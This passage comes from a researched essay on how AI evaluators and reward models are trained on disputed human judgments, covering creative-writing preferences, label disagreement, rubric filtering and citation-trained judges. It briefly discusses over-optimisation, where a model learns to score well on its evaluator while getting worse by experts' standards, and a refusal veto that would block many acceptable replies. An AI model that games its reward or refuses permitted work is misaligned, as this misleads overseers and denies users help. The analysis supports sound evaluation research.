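The study mainly reports odds ratios, and the percentages in the first row are derived from them. The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages because each divides the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's odds. For the model trained on books, the general readers' odds ratio of 5.42 means they chose the AI passage 70% of the time.

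With ordinary prompting, one group preferred the human passages and the other preferred the AI passages. After the further training, both groups preferred the AI passages, general readers by a wider margin. The general public's preference was weaker in a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, where 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text.

A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers agreed only about 54% of the time. Averaging still improves reliability. If kappa is used to estimate the ICC, which is reasonable for two-way choices, the average of 19 such readers has a reliability of about 0.62, compared with 0.68 for three trained writers. The low agreement also makes LitBench's 56.4% look better, because if its readers were as divided as these, even a perfect evaluator could have matched individual readers no more than about two thirds of the time. Neither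 study asked readers to judge the same pair twice, so some of the disagreement may be inconsistency like that Hodgson found in wine judges.

The trained writers' higher agreement has more than one possible explanation. They disliked passages that a detector could identify as AI text, and clichés explained some of that dislike. But they agreed even more after the further training had made the AI passages almost undetectable, so they weren't only recognising AI text. They had the practice that Hume wanted in a critic, but they had gained it in similar American programmes and may share preferences that other good critics would reject.

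In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared the reasons that the writers and a panel of 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. The writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images, and quoted the lines they meant. One general reader objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for long sentences. The complaint is a fair report of that reader's experience, but as a judgment of the imitation it penalises the passage for matching Wallace's style.

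Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar division among 101 readers from five earlier studies. They modelled each reader's choices using 17 features of the text, and the readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The other, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and shifts of mood. Business students preferred AI texts 58% of the time, while one set of critics and writers did 2% of the time.

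Those percentages exaggerate the effect of expertise because the groups read different texts. The students compared a small model's film synopses with ones by ordinary writers, while the critics compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. The experiment with 28 writers and 516 readers is better evidence that experts and other readers have different tastes, because both groups judged the same passages.

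### Originality depends on what already exists

A reader comparing two stories can judge which is better told, but can't tell from the pair whether either is original. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four AI models write 20,000 stories, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, which included characters' names, settings and professions. A reader who meets a lighthouse keeper called Elias in one preference pair may find him charming and choose his story without knowing how many other stories he appears in.

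Checking a story against a large library for unfamiliar wording is a poor way for an evaluator to measure originality, because a page of random words would score very well. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) reviews studies that count word sequences not found in earlier texts, and notes that these counts don't match experts' judgments of creativity.

Asking a model which story is more creative can produce unreliable judgments. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested small models from two families, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, by asking them to choose between a story and the same words in random order. When asked which text was "more creative", every model that had received this training failed the check, and one chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. When asked which was better,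 they all passed. Another approach is to break creativity into parts. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that creativity involves novelty and surprise as well as diversity, and trains models directly on several such qualities.

Expert labels can undervalue originality too. When writers learned from Chakrabarty and Dhillon that they had preferred AI passages, one said she had been judging mainly on readability and might have chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. Many of the writers also said they had lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing.

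Tastes also change, although perhaps slowly. LitBench's evaluator was trained on votes from before 2023 and still predicted later votes well. This is weaker evidence that it can judge a style nobody had tried before 2023.

### Whether training narrows what gets written

Suppose 60 of every 100 readers prefer hopeful endings and 40 prefer bleak ones. An evaluator that learns this will score the hopeful ending higher every time, and a model trained to get higher scores from it will stop writing bleak endings. The evaluator correctly predicts what most readers prefer, but the other 40% no longer get the endings they like.

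AI stories resemble one another more than human stories do. D K and Hatzel collected human stories for 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. Annotators read one story and chose which of two others had the closer plot. When the first story came from a model, they picked another model's story over a person's 91% of the time. A larger automated comparison measured how often the closer story came from the same source as the first. The rate was usually 80–90% for commercial and mid-sized open models, but 31% for people. All the human stories had at least 100 upvotes, so popular stories can be varied when many different people write them.

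To see where in training this sameness arises, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had four successive versions of one model continue stories from *The New Yorker*. They measured how much style varied from story to story, with human writing set to 1:

| Version of the model | Variation in style |
|---|---|
| **Raw model** | 6.03 |
| **After imitating example answers** | 0.84 |
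| **After learning from preference pairs** | 0.49 |
| **After training on tasks that a program can check** | 0.52 |

The largest fall happened before any preference training, but the raw model's figure is partly due to erratic writing. Most of the fall below the human level happened during training on the preference pairs. By the end of training, continuations of *New Yorker* stories and of amateur stories were almost identical in style, and both were closer to the amateur fiction.

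Li and colleagues consider the objection that training may simply tone down excess, as a good editor does. They reply that the final model ended up further from human writers in its use of emotion than the raw model, but their figures don't support this. Sentences expressing conflict made up 47% of the raw model's text, 20% of the human text and 7.5% of the final model's, so the final model was closer to the human text. Their stronger reply is that the final model's style moved away from that of *The New Yorker*, which has excellent editors. They didn't test whether readers notice the difference, and they can't say whether preferences, the example answers or something else caused it.

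Readers' taste is one plausible cause of the repetition in models' fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research suggesting that annotators prefer familiar text, which would push a model towards safe choices. Hamilton and Mimno found that lighthouse stories weren't common enough in the training data to explain how often models write them, so some step in training must have amplified the pattern.

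Other results suggest that this narrowing does not always happen and can be avoided. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference training increased the variety of words and sentence structures in creative writing. The good texts repeated one another more, but there were so many more of them that the number of distinct good texts also rose. For example, if a model goes from 20 good stories in 100, all with different plots, to 80 that share 40 plots, readers gain 20 plots. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that standard preference training often greatly reduces variety, but that choosing unusual, high-quality texts as the winners in training restores it.

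Nik Khah and Bahreini looked for a feedback loop in which models trained to write predictably also come to reward predictable writing. Training made the stories 7–25% less surprising to an outside model but barely changed the models' preferences as judges. Their preference for the more predictable story could have grown by at most about five percentage points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. This is good evidence against the loop in these two model families. The study didn't test a reward model trained on readers' votes, which could favour familiar work because the readers do.

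The narrowing may also affect human writers. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance improved individual stories but made the stories more alike.

Together, these findings are strong evidence that AI models write more alike than people do, and fairly good evidence that training contributes to this. The evidence that the average reader's taste is responsible is much weaker. A developer could test this directly by training copies of one model on labels from different groups of readers and comparing the range of stories each copy writes.

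### When a crowd is the right judge

Developers can still legitimately train an AI evaluator to predict a crowd's preferences, provided they say that this is the target. A publisher of light fiction needs to know what its customers will enjoy, and those customers may not share the taste of 28 graduates of writing programmes. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) argues that general readers show whether a text is accessible and moving, while experts judge its technique and its place in a tradition, and recommends using both.

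An evaluator's name has to specify whose preferences it predicts, because preferences differ between crowds. LitBench's evaluator predicted 78% of Reddit users' preferences but only 54% of those in LM Arena, where a different crowd compares chatbots' answers. It should therefore be described as predicting votes on r/WritingPrompts rather than measuring writing quality.

Training a writing model to please a particular crowd can narrow what it writes, even if developers disclose whose preferences they used. Using predicted preferences only to choose among finished stories doesn't change the stories themselves. For that purpose, a developer could report the crowd's and the critics' predicted preferences separately. An editor could then see that a story would probably please Reddit users but bore trained writers, which an average of the two scores would hide.

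## Training methods for labels that disagree

To show an editor the predicted preferences of a crowd and a panel of critics side by side, a developer must keep the two groups' labels separate. More often, developers settle disagreements with a vote before training starts. Researchers have tried several ways to keep more of the information in the labels, and each has a drawback.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

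Zhang and colleagues first asked whether the disagreements in preference data were worth keeping. They took pairs of chatbot replies for which judges had chosen different winners. These made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset in which judges score each reply from 1 to 5. They sorted the causes into ten types, more than one of which could apply to a pair:

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
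|---|---|---|
| **Length and amount of detail** | 38% | 44% |
| **Layout, such as lists or paragraphs** | 20% | 32% |
| **A request with several valid readings** | 20% | 22% |
| **Taste, as in a poem** | 14% | 22% |
| **Technical level** | 10% | 10% |
| **Errors in a reply** | 14% | 24% |
| **Refusing for safety reasons** | 16% | 0% |
| **Refusing for lack of ability** | 4% | 4% |
| **One reply refuses, the other complies** | 5% | 4% |
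| **Both refuse, in different ways** | 20% | 0% |

Errors contributed to at most a quarter of the disagreements, and most of the other causes concern what a reader wants from a reply. However, the researchers inferred these causes from the text without asking the judges, and their classifications agreed only moderately (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). The datasets also contain only one verdict per judge on each pair, so some apparent differences in taste could be inconsistency by individual judges.

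A small gap between a standard reward model's scores for two replies does not reliably show that annotators disagreed about them, because it can also mean that everyone found the replies about equally good. When Zhang and colleagues used the gap to tell pairs that strongly divided annotators from pairs they agreed on, the AUC was 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing.

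Their alternative predicts two numbers for each reply, an average score and a spread. The gap between replies A and B then varies from judge to judge. A gap of less than half a point either way counts as a tie, a gap of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted shares match the labels that the judges gave. Here are the predictions for two pairs in which A leads by one point on average:

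| Standard deviation of the gap | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 points** | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| **2 points** | 40% | 20% | 17% | 12% | 11% |

Almost no judges prefer B in the first pair, but nearly a quarter do in the second. A model that output only A's one-point lead would give both pairs the same result.

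On MultiPref, this method raised the AUC for spotting divided pairs to 0.615, and the model still picked the preferred reply 66% of the time, the same as the standard model. On HelpSteer2, the best version predicted how many judges would give each score from 1 to 5. It reached an AUC of 0.648 but lost about two points of accuracy. The gains are useful but small. If the predictions for divided and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.615 means a cut-off that catches a third of the divided pairs also flags a fifth of the agreed ones. Borgohain and Mariathas had similar trouble predicting where physicians would disagree.

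A predicted spread also can't show who is on which side. As in the 70/30 vote example, it could reflect two fixed camps or a single group that wavers. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive pairs from training or handling them specially. If a developer removes them, users will still send similar requests, and the model will answer based on what it learned from other data.

The case for removing divisive items from tests is stronger. An LLM judge named a winner in 74% of MultiPref's divided pairs and 73% of the agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues used their model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that relies on an LLM judge. On 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the compliant reply every time. On six ambiguous prompts, a chatbot asked the user to clarify, and that reply lost in five of them. A developer who chose a cautious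 policy would lose marks on such a test for a choice that many people support.

### Checking a judge when two answers are acceptable

Developers usually test LLM judges against one "gold" answer per item, which can lead them to pick the wrong judge, as Guerdan and colleagues showed in a comparison of toxicity judges. The published version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges chosen using one answer per item performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with several answers allowed.

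Suppose a chatbot writes, "Your brother sounds like an idiot. Stop lending him money." Raters must decide whether this is toxic, but the instructions don't specify whether toxicity includes insulting an absent person or only attacking the reader. Eight of ten raters find both answers reasonable, and the other two accept only "toxic". Because the form allows only one answer, the eight all tick "not toxic" to avoid accusing anyone unfairly, and "not toxic" becomes the official label.

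Two LLM judges rate the same reply:

| | Answers it finds reasonable | Answer if it must pick one | Matches the label? | Squared distance from the raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | Not toxic | Not toxic | Yes | 1.04 |
| **Judge 2** | Both | Toxic | No | 0.04 |

The last column compares the labels each judge accepts with those the raters accept. All ten raters accept "toxic" and 80% accept "not toxic", which gives the pair (1, 0.8). Judge 1's pair is (0, 1), so its squared distance from the raters' pair is 1² + 0.2² = 1.04. Judge 2's pair is (1, 1), so its squared distance is 0.2² = 0.04. A developer who wants to block anything a reader could reasonably call toxic needs Judge 2, but the usual test selects Judge 1.

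Guerdan and colleagues recommend writing instructions that settle the ambiguity wherever possible. Here, one sentence about absent people would be enough. Where instructions can't settle it, they recommend asking raters to tick every answer they find reasonable. A developer who already has single answers can collect both kinds of rating on about 100 items and use them to estimate the rest, which worked almost as well in their experiments.

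In those experiments, each human rater had given only one answer, and nobody asked which others they would have accepted. The researchers instead assumed various rates at which a rater who chose one answer would also accept the other. At rates below 20–30%, a simpler method that compares the full split of single answers did nearly as well. The benefit therefore depends on how often real raters find both answers acceptable, which the study didn't measure. Some raters might also tick both boxes to avoid a hard decision.

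### One model for each expert

Neither method keeps track of which expert holds which view. A developer can do that by training a separate evaluator on each expert's labels, as Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, did for nine experts who had scored business proposals. The experts, three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, rated six qualities, including technical validity and market size. Lin and colleagues adapted a small Llama model to each expert with a handful of that expert's scores and counted how often it then gave exactly the expert's score on other proposals:

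| Method | Average match over nine experts |
|---|---|
| **No information about the expert** | 16% |
| **Scored examples in the prompt** | 27% |
| **Editing the model, with the expert's background** | 29% |
| **Fine-tuning on the expert's scores** | 33% |

Model editing makes targeted changes to a model's weights, usually to correct a fact. Lin and colleagues used it to insert a description of the expert, and they expected fuller descriptions to work better. Adding the expert's stated criteria to the background lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left one unchanged and raised one. Accuracy fell by three points on average, though one expert's model lost 13. When they also added the expert's reasoning about sample proposals, average accuracy was five points lower than with the background alone.

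Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words. They also note that the experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the descriptions may be rationalisations. Both explanations are plausible, but the editing method could also be at fault, since it was designed for facts and not for long passages about standards. Inserting a different expert's criteria would be a fair test. If that did equal harm, the problem would lie in the editing and not in what the experts wrote. The study used one small model, and a larger one might make better use of written criteria.

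Accuracy also varied by quality, from 36% for technical validity to 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the low figures to the outside knowledge or value judgments that some qualities require. That can't fully explain the 4%, because picking at random from ten grades would be right 10% of the time. The model probably scored innovativeness consistently too high or too low, which a developer could correct without learning anything about the expert's taste.

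The experts were also inconsistent over time. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, they gave the same score 37.5% of the time and changed the rest by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are very rough. But if experts really repeat their scores that rarely, even a perfect model of an expert would match between 38% and 61% of single scores, so a 33% match rate is less of a failure than it looks.

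*TIGER* had much more data for its separate reward models. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas on a five-point scale. The table shows how often each model picked the idea that the researcher had rated higher:

| Reward model trained on ratings from | PhD 1's choices | PhD 2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| **The same researcher** | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| **The other researcher** | 74.7% | 74.6% |
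| **The best of three language models** | 67.1% | 62.0% |

Models trained on a researcher's own ratings did only slightly better than models trained on the other researcher's, by two points for the first researcher and five for the second. Most of what the models learned was common to both people. Ratings from language models were a much poorer substitute, but the models trained on them also received a literature review, which makes that comparison less clear. Two researchers are too few to show how much taste varies across a field. For these two, a shared model with a small adjustment for each person might have worked about as well and needed far fewer than 2,000 ratings from each.

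*TIGER* then used each reward model to train an idea generator. One researcher preferred their own generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. Choosing at random would produce a combined total of at least 36 out of 60 about 8% of the time. Neither researcher compared their own generator's ideas with those of the other's generator, so any preference could reflect generally better ideas rather than a better fit to personal taste.

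A further test, in which the language model GPT-5.6 Terra played the researcher, suggests that general quality mattered more than taste. The full training reward combined a score for Terra's taste with checks on matters such as feasibility and faithfulness to earlier work. The generator lost to the full version in 51 of 76 comparisons when trained without the taste score, and in 69 when trained without the quality checks. A generator trained on taste alone can probably raise its score with ideas that merely resemble what the researcher likes. Even a successful personal evaluator would copy the researcher's blind spots along with their judgment.

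### Dropping criteria that a judge can't apply consistently

People tend to agree more on a rubric's narrow criteria than on one broad verdict, but the LLM judges that apply rubrics in training can score the same text differently on different runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found this inconsistency, and recent models still show it. In *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three models each graded the same 100 answers to finance and law questions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same total every time for 76% of the answers, Claude Opus 5 for 62%, and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash for 40%.

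If a judge passes an answer on one run and would fail it on the next, training rewards luck. Yin and colleagues' method tries to detect this for each criterion separately. The model in training writes 16 answers to a question, and the judge applies every criterion to every answer five times. The method then estimates:

reliability = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance within an answer / 5)

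This is the formula for averaging several reviewers' scores, applied to repeated verdicts from one judge. Suppose the judge has a 90% chance of passing each answer in one half of the set and a 10% chance of passing each answer in the other half. The variance between answers is 0.16, the variance within an answer is 0.09, and the reliability is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.018) ≈ 0.90. If the probabilities for a vaguer criterion are 60% and 40%, the variances are 0.01 and 0.24, and the reliability is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.048) ≈ 0.17. The method keeps a criterion for a question only if there is at least a 55% chance that its reliability is one half or more.

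Filtering the criteria improved the trained models on all five test sets. On HealthBench, a small model's score rose from 46.2% to 49.7% and a larger one's from 69.7% to 74.3%. Removing the same share of criteria at random lowered the small model's score to 43.1%, so the gain depended on which criteria were removed. A stricter filter that removed 26% of the criteria also did worse than no filter, at 44.6%.

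The same LLM judge graded both the training and the tests, so the models might have learned to produce answers that judge scores highly. A blind comparison by human experts helps rule this out. The experts preferred the filtered model's answer to 72 of 100 HealthBench questions and the unfiltered model's to nine, with 19 ties. On finance and law, the count was 79 to 18.

To protect the most important criteria, Yin and colleagues never drop one worth eight points or more, whether it adds or subtracts points, but this also leaves the noise from those criteria in the reward. Among the rest, the LLM judge may be least consistent on criteria that require judgment, such as whether the tone suits a frightened patient. In the clinical benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, physicians agreed least about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient. If LLM judges are inconsistent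 on the same questions, the filter will leave a reward made up mostly of things that are easy to check.

Yin and colleagues' own audit offers some reassurance, but its figures are hard to reconcile. Experts looked at individual verdicts, each on one criterion applied to one answer, and marked about 13–15% of the finance and law verdicts as ones that shouldn't count. The filter had dropped most of these. The main judge's verdicts differed from the experts' on 27.8% of items without the filter and only 1.8% with it. Filtering removes items without changing the remaining verdicts, and the filter and the experts together set aside only 16% of the items, so at least 11.8% should still have been wrong. The experts labelled the items separately for each method, so their labels may have changed. The blind preferences are better evidence that the filter helped, though they don't show which criteria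 it removed.

The method also deals only with a judge's disagreement with itself. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study read "boundaries" in two incompatible ways. An LLM judge that always followed one reading would look perfectly reliable, so the filter would keep the criterion and give no sign that experts disputed it. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they measure reproducibility, not correctness. When they removed randomness from the judge's output, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than when it reasoned at length.

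### Going back to the experts during training

All these methods collect expert judgments before training begins. As a model trains, it produces new kinds of answer that the experts never saw, and it can learn to score well on the evaluator while getting worse by the experts' standards. This is called over-optimisation. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, return to the expert at intervals to correct the evaluator:

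1. Train the model against a cheap evaluator for 50 steps.
2. Have the expert grade about 100 new outputs.
3. If the expert's grades haven't clearly fallen, go back to step 1.
4. If they have, collect the expert's written comments on fresh outputs, use them to update the evaluator, and then continue.

They tested this on 1,000-word short stories and on plans for a first experiment in AI alignment research. In both cases a stronger language model, Claude Opus, played the expert. To see how much improvement was possible, they also trained on the expert's own scores throughout, which took over 100,000 judgments and raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows what share of that improvement each cheaper method achieved:

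| Evaluator | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Never updated, stopped at its best point** | 8% | 39% |
| **New rubrics written from the expert's comments** | 35%, with 1/50 of the judgments | 35%, with 1/30 |
| **Fine-tuned on the comments, small budget** | about 80%, with 1/20 | 100%, with 1/10 |
| **Fine-tuned on the comments, large budget** | 100%, with 1/3 | – |

Rewriting the rubric helped with stories but not with research plans, where the evaluator did slightly better if nobody updated it. Fine-tuning worked much better. The fine-tuned evaluators held up well enough that Ye and Benton departed from the four steps and updated them on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for the expert's grades to fall. Most of the rubric version's budget went to checking for over-optimisation and choosing between candidate evaluators.

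An evaluator trained only on the expert's numerical scores went wrong within 200 steps after every update, while one trained only on the expert's written comments did as well as one trained on both. LitBench's evaluator, by contrast, lost accuracy when it learned to give reasons, but those reasons came from GPT-4.1, whereas Ye and Benton's comments came from the expert who gave the scores.

Even the small budget, one twentieth of the judgments, is roughly 7,500 stories. A human editor spending 15 minutes on each would need about a year of full-time work, and training would have to pause for each batch. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

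The main weakness for contested work is that there was only one expert, Opus. Its scores for the same story varied by four or five points out of 100, but no second expert graded with different standards. Suppose that Dr Adams and Dr Brown, the psychiatrists who disagreed about how directive a chatbot should be, both graded a model as it trained. Over one round, its replies become more directive. Dr Adams's average grade rises from 60 to 70 and Dr Brown's falls from 60 to 50, so the average of the two stays at 60. By Dr Brown's grades, the model is over-optimised and training should stop, but by Dr Adams's, training should continue.

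### Whose view counts

Suppose a developer solved all these technical problems and had an evaluator that correctly predicted that 60% of psychiatrists would prefer the directive reply and 40% the open one. The chatbot would still have to send one reply. The percentages don't determine which one, so someone has to decide how to use them to choose.

If 60% of experts favor the directive reply, a chatbot that always follows the majority would never give the reply the other 40% favor. It could instead choose at random, giving the directive reply 60% of the time. Each reply would then be given as often as experts favor it, but two people who sent the same message could receive different care by chance.

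Another rule, which Zhang and colleagues mention for unsafe requests, is to have the model refuse if any judge thinks it should. This gives the most cautious judge a veto, and adding judges makes refusal more likely. If each expert independently objects to 5% of acceptable replies, a panel of ten will block 40% of them.

A developer could also leave the decision to the hospital or crisis service that runs the chatbot, much as hospitals set their own cut-offs for treatment. Patients and regulators would then know whom to question about it, but the same message would get different answers from different services.

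Asking the person which kind of help they want still takes Dr Brown's side, since Dr Brown's reply asked the same thing. Dr Adams would object that someone who has hardly slept and can't see the point of anything may be in no state to choose.

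## When the outcome arrives late or never

If Dr Adams and Dr Brown differ only in their forecasts, a crisis service could settle their disagreement by following up the people who received each reply. Without that follow-up, the two psychiatrists can label replies for years without learning which of them forecasts better, and the experience will not make their labels any better informed.

### When experience makes an expert better

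*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. The two psychologists expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions. The situation must offer valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

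Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests turned positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers eventually helped them identify the cues they were using. Some cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. These nurses' judgments would make excellent labels, while a rubric written from textbooks would have left out some of the cues they relied on.

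Stock pickers fail the first condition because any public sign that a share will rise has already affected its price. Kahneman and Klein make a similar point about long-term political forecasts, citing a study in which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Psychotherapists fail the second condition for some of their judgments. They get plenty of feedback on the short-term effects of their work, but feedback on their long-term judgments is sparse, late and hard to interpret. Kahneman and Klein call this mix of skilled and unskilled judgment fractionated expertise, and experts often can't tell which of their judgments are unskilled. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well. He still felt sure after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. Asking experts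 how confident they are, as Baig and colleagues did for *TASTE*, is therefore a poor substitute for finding out whether they were right.

Peer reviewers are in a similar position to the therapists. A reviewer learns within weeks whether the other reviewers agreed, but would have to look up the citations years later to learn whether the paper mattered. Reviewers can therefore learn to agree with colleagues more easily than they can learn to recognise important work.

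Feedback can also be quick, clear and wrong. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early 20th century who often correctly predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. An editor who publishes and promotes a paper could make a milder version of this mistake by treating its many citations as evidence of good judgment, since publication itself brings readers.

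A statistical model can outperform the experts it learns from, even without data on outcomes. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's verdicts, and the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician because it applied the clinician's own standards consistently. But a formula fitted to verdicts can't discover a cue that the clinician ignores. To do that, a model needs to learn from what happened to the patients. In a review of 136 comparisons in clinical psychology and medicine, models of various kinds did better than clinicians in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in eight.

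### Review scores and citations seven years later

In 2021 Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014 had gathered. They used the logarithm of each count, so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate, and compared it with the reviewers' average scores:

| Reviewers' score | Papers | Correlation with citations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quality, accepted papers** | 414 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
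| **Quality, rejected papers** | 680 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| **Potential impact, accepted papers** | 414 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| **Reviewer's confidence, accepted papers** | 414 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. However, selection would produce some of this contrast even if reviewers judged every paper equally well. The conference accepted about a quarter of its submissions, mostly those with the highest scores, so the accepted papers' scores lie close together. As with the funded grant proposals that Pier and colleagues studied, a narrow range lowers the correlation:

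correlation in the selected group = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Here ρ is the correlation among all submissions, and u is the standard deviation of scores in one group, accepted or rejected, divided by that of all submissions. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top quarter, u is about 0.49 for the accepted papers and 0.73 for the rejected ones. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers then implies about 0.29 among all submissions and 0.15 among accepted papers.

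Selection therefore explains a fall from 0.22 to about 0.15, roughly two fifths of the difference. The actual figure of 0.05 is lower than 0.15 by slightly less than two standard errors, once the uncertainty in both correlations is included. This is modest evidence that reviewers really are worse at ranking good papers by their future influence.

The calculation also suggests what would count as a good correlation. The two committees' scores had a correlation of 0.55 across all the papers they shared. The same formula predicts that this would fall to about 0.31 among the papers that one committee ranked in the top quarter. If a second panel's answers to the same question would correlate no more strongly than that, a low correlation with citations is less surprising.

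Two features of the data complicate the comparison. Committees discussed papers and didn't just accept those with the highest scores. A paper accepted with a low score probably had some other strength, such as a reviewer who argued hard for it, and such papers lower the correlation among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence also found only 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. If the others were mostly weak papers that never appeared anywhere, the correlation for all rejected papers could be higher than 0.22.

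Committees selected papers mainly on quality, so the impact and confidence scores probably kept more of their natural range, which gave them an advantage over the quality score. It's still odd that confidence predicted citations best, since it was meant to describe the reviewer and not the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers are also more likely to cite. The two committees' confidence scores had a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.27 for their impact scores, which supports this explanation. Cortes and Lawrence recommend that conferences collect separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, which would help a developer who wants to predict influence.

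None of this proves that reviewers misjudged quality. The form had a separate question about impact, and a rigorous paper on a narrow subject may deserve a high mark and few citations. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. It would probably lose a preference pair labeled by the conference's decisions and almost certainly win one labeled by citations. Both labels could be defensible if the paper was influential but flawed.

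### Outcomes that only some cases have

Cortes and Lawrence could at least look for the rejected papers, but often an outcome exists only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. This problem is known as selective labels.

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients and has a definitive but expensive test for a disease. A doctor chooses the 100 who look most likely to have it, and 30 test positive. The clinic learns nothing about the other 900. All of the following possibilities fit its records equally well:

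| Rate of disease among the 900 untested | Cases missed | Share of all cases that the doctor caught |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0 | 100% |
| **2%** | 18 | 63% |
| **10%** | 90 | 25% |

A developer who marks the 900 as healthy will train a model to predict which patients the doctor tests. For example, if the doctor overlooks the disease in young women, the model will too, but it will still score extremely well because the test set contains the same false labels.

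Training only on the 100 tested patients avoids the false labels but can make the model overestimate the risk of disease. Suppose 200 of the clinic's patients have chest pain on their records. The doctor tests the 50 who look grey and unwell, and 20 of them have the disease. Of the other 150, three have it. The records mention chest pain but not how anyone looked, so the model learns that 40% of patients with chest pain are ill. The true figure is 23 in 200, or 11.5%, and more records of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the 40% figure without correcting it.

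The most reliable remedy is to test some patients at random. If the clinic tested 90 of the 900 and found two cases, its best estimate would be 20 missed cases, though the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 70. A larger sample would narrow the range, but it would mean testing many people who probably don't need it. If patients are assigned to doctors by chance, a developer can also compare doctors who test many patients with doctors who test few. The first group's extra tests give some idea of what the second group misses.

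Research has the same gap. Unfunded proposals produce no papers to cite, so a model trained on the results of funded work learns little about the ideas that panels turned down. Funding a few rejected proposals at random would fill the gap in the same way as random testing.

### An evaluator trained on citations

Citations are late and incomplete, but plentiful. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used them to train an evaluator called Scientific Judge. They formed 720,341 pairs of papers published through 2024, about 83% of them in physics. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and had similar dates. Given both titles and abstracts, the model wrote out its reasoning and chose one paper. Training rewarded it for choosing the paper with more citations.

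They tested the trained model on 1,000 further pairs and on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, which was after the training period. A model earned credit for a pair only if it chose correctly with the papers in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

| | Main test | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model before training (Qwen3-30B)** | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| **Scientific Judge** | 82.7% | 83.1% |
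| **GPT-5.4** | 81.6% | – |

Training on citations improved accuracy, including on 194 pairs of papers published after the original model's release, where it rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, so the model can't simply have remembered which papers became famous.

The comparison with GPT-5.4 is much less clear, because the lead of 1.1 percentage points amounts to 11 pairs in 1,000 and could easily be luck. A majority vote of three general models with no special training scored 84.4%, although its test was easier because each pair appeared in only one order. Citation training brought a fairly small model up to the level of much larger ones, but these figures don't show that it taught the model anything the larger ones hadn't already learned from general text.

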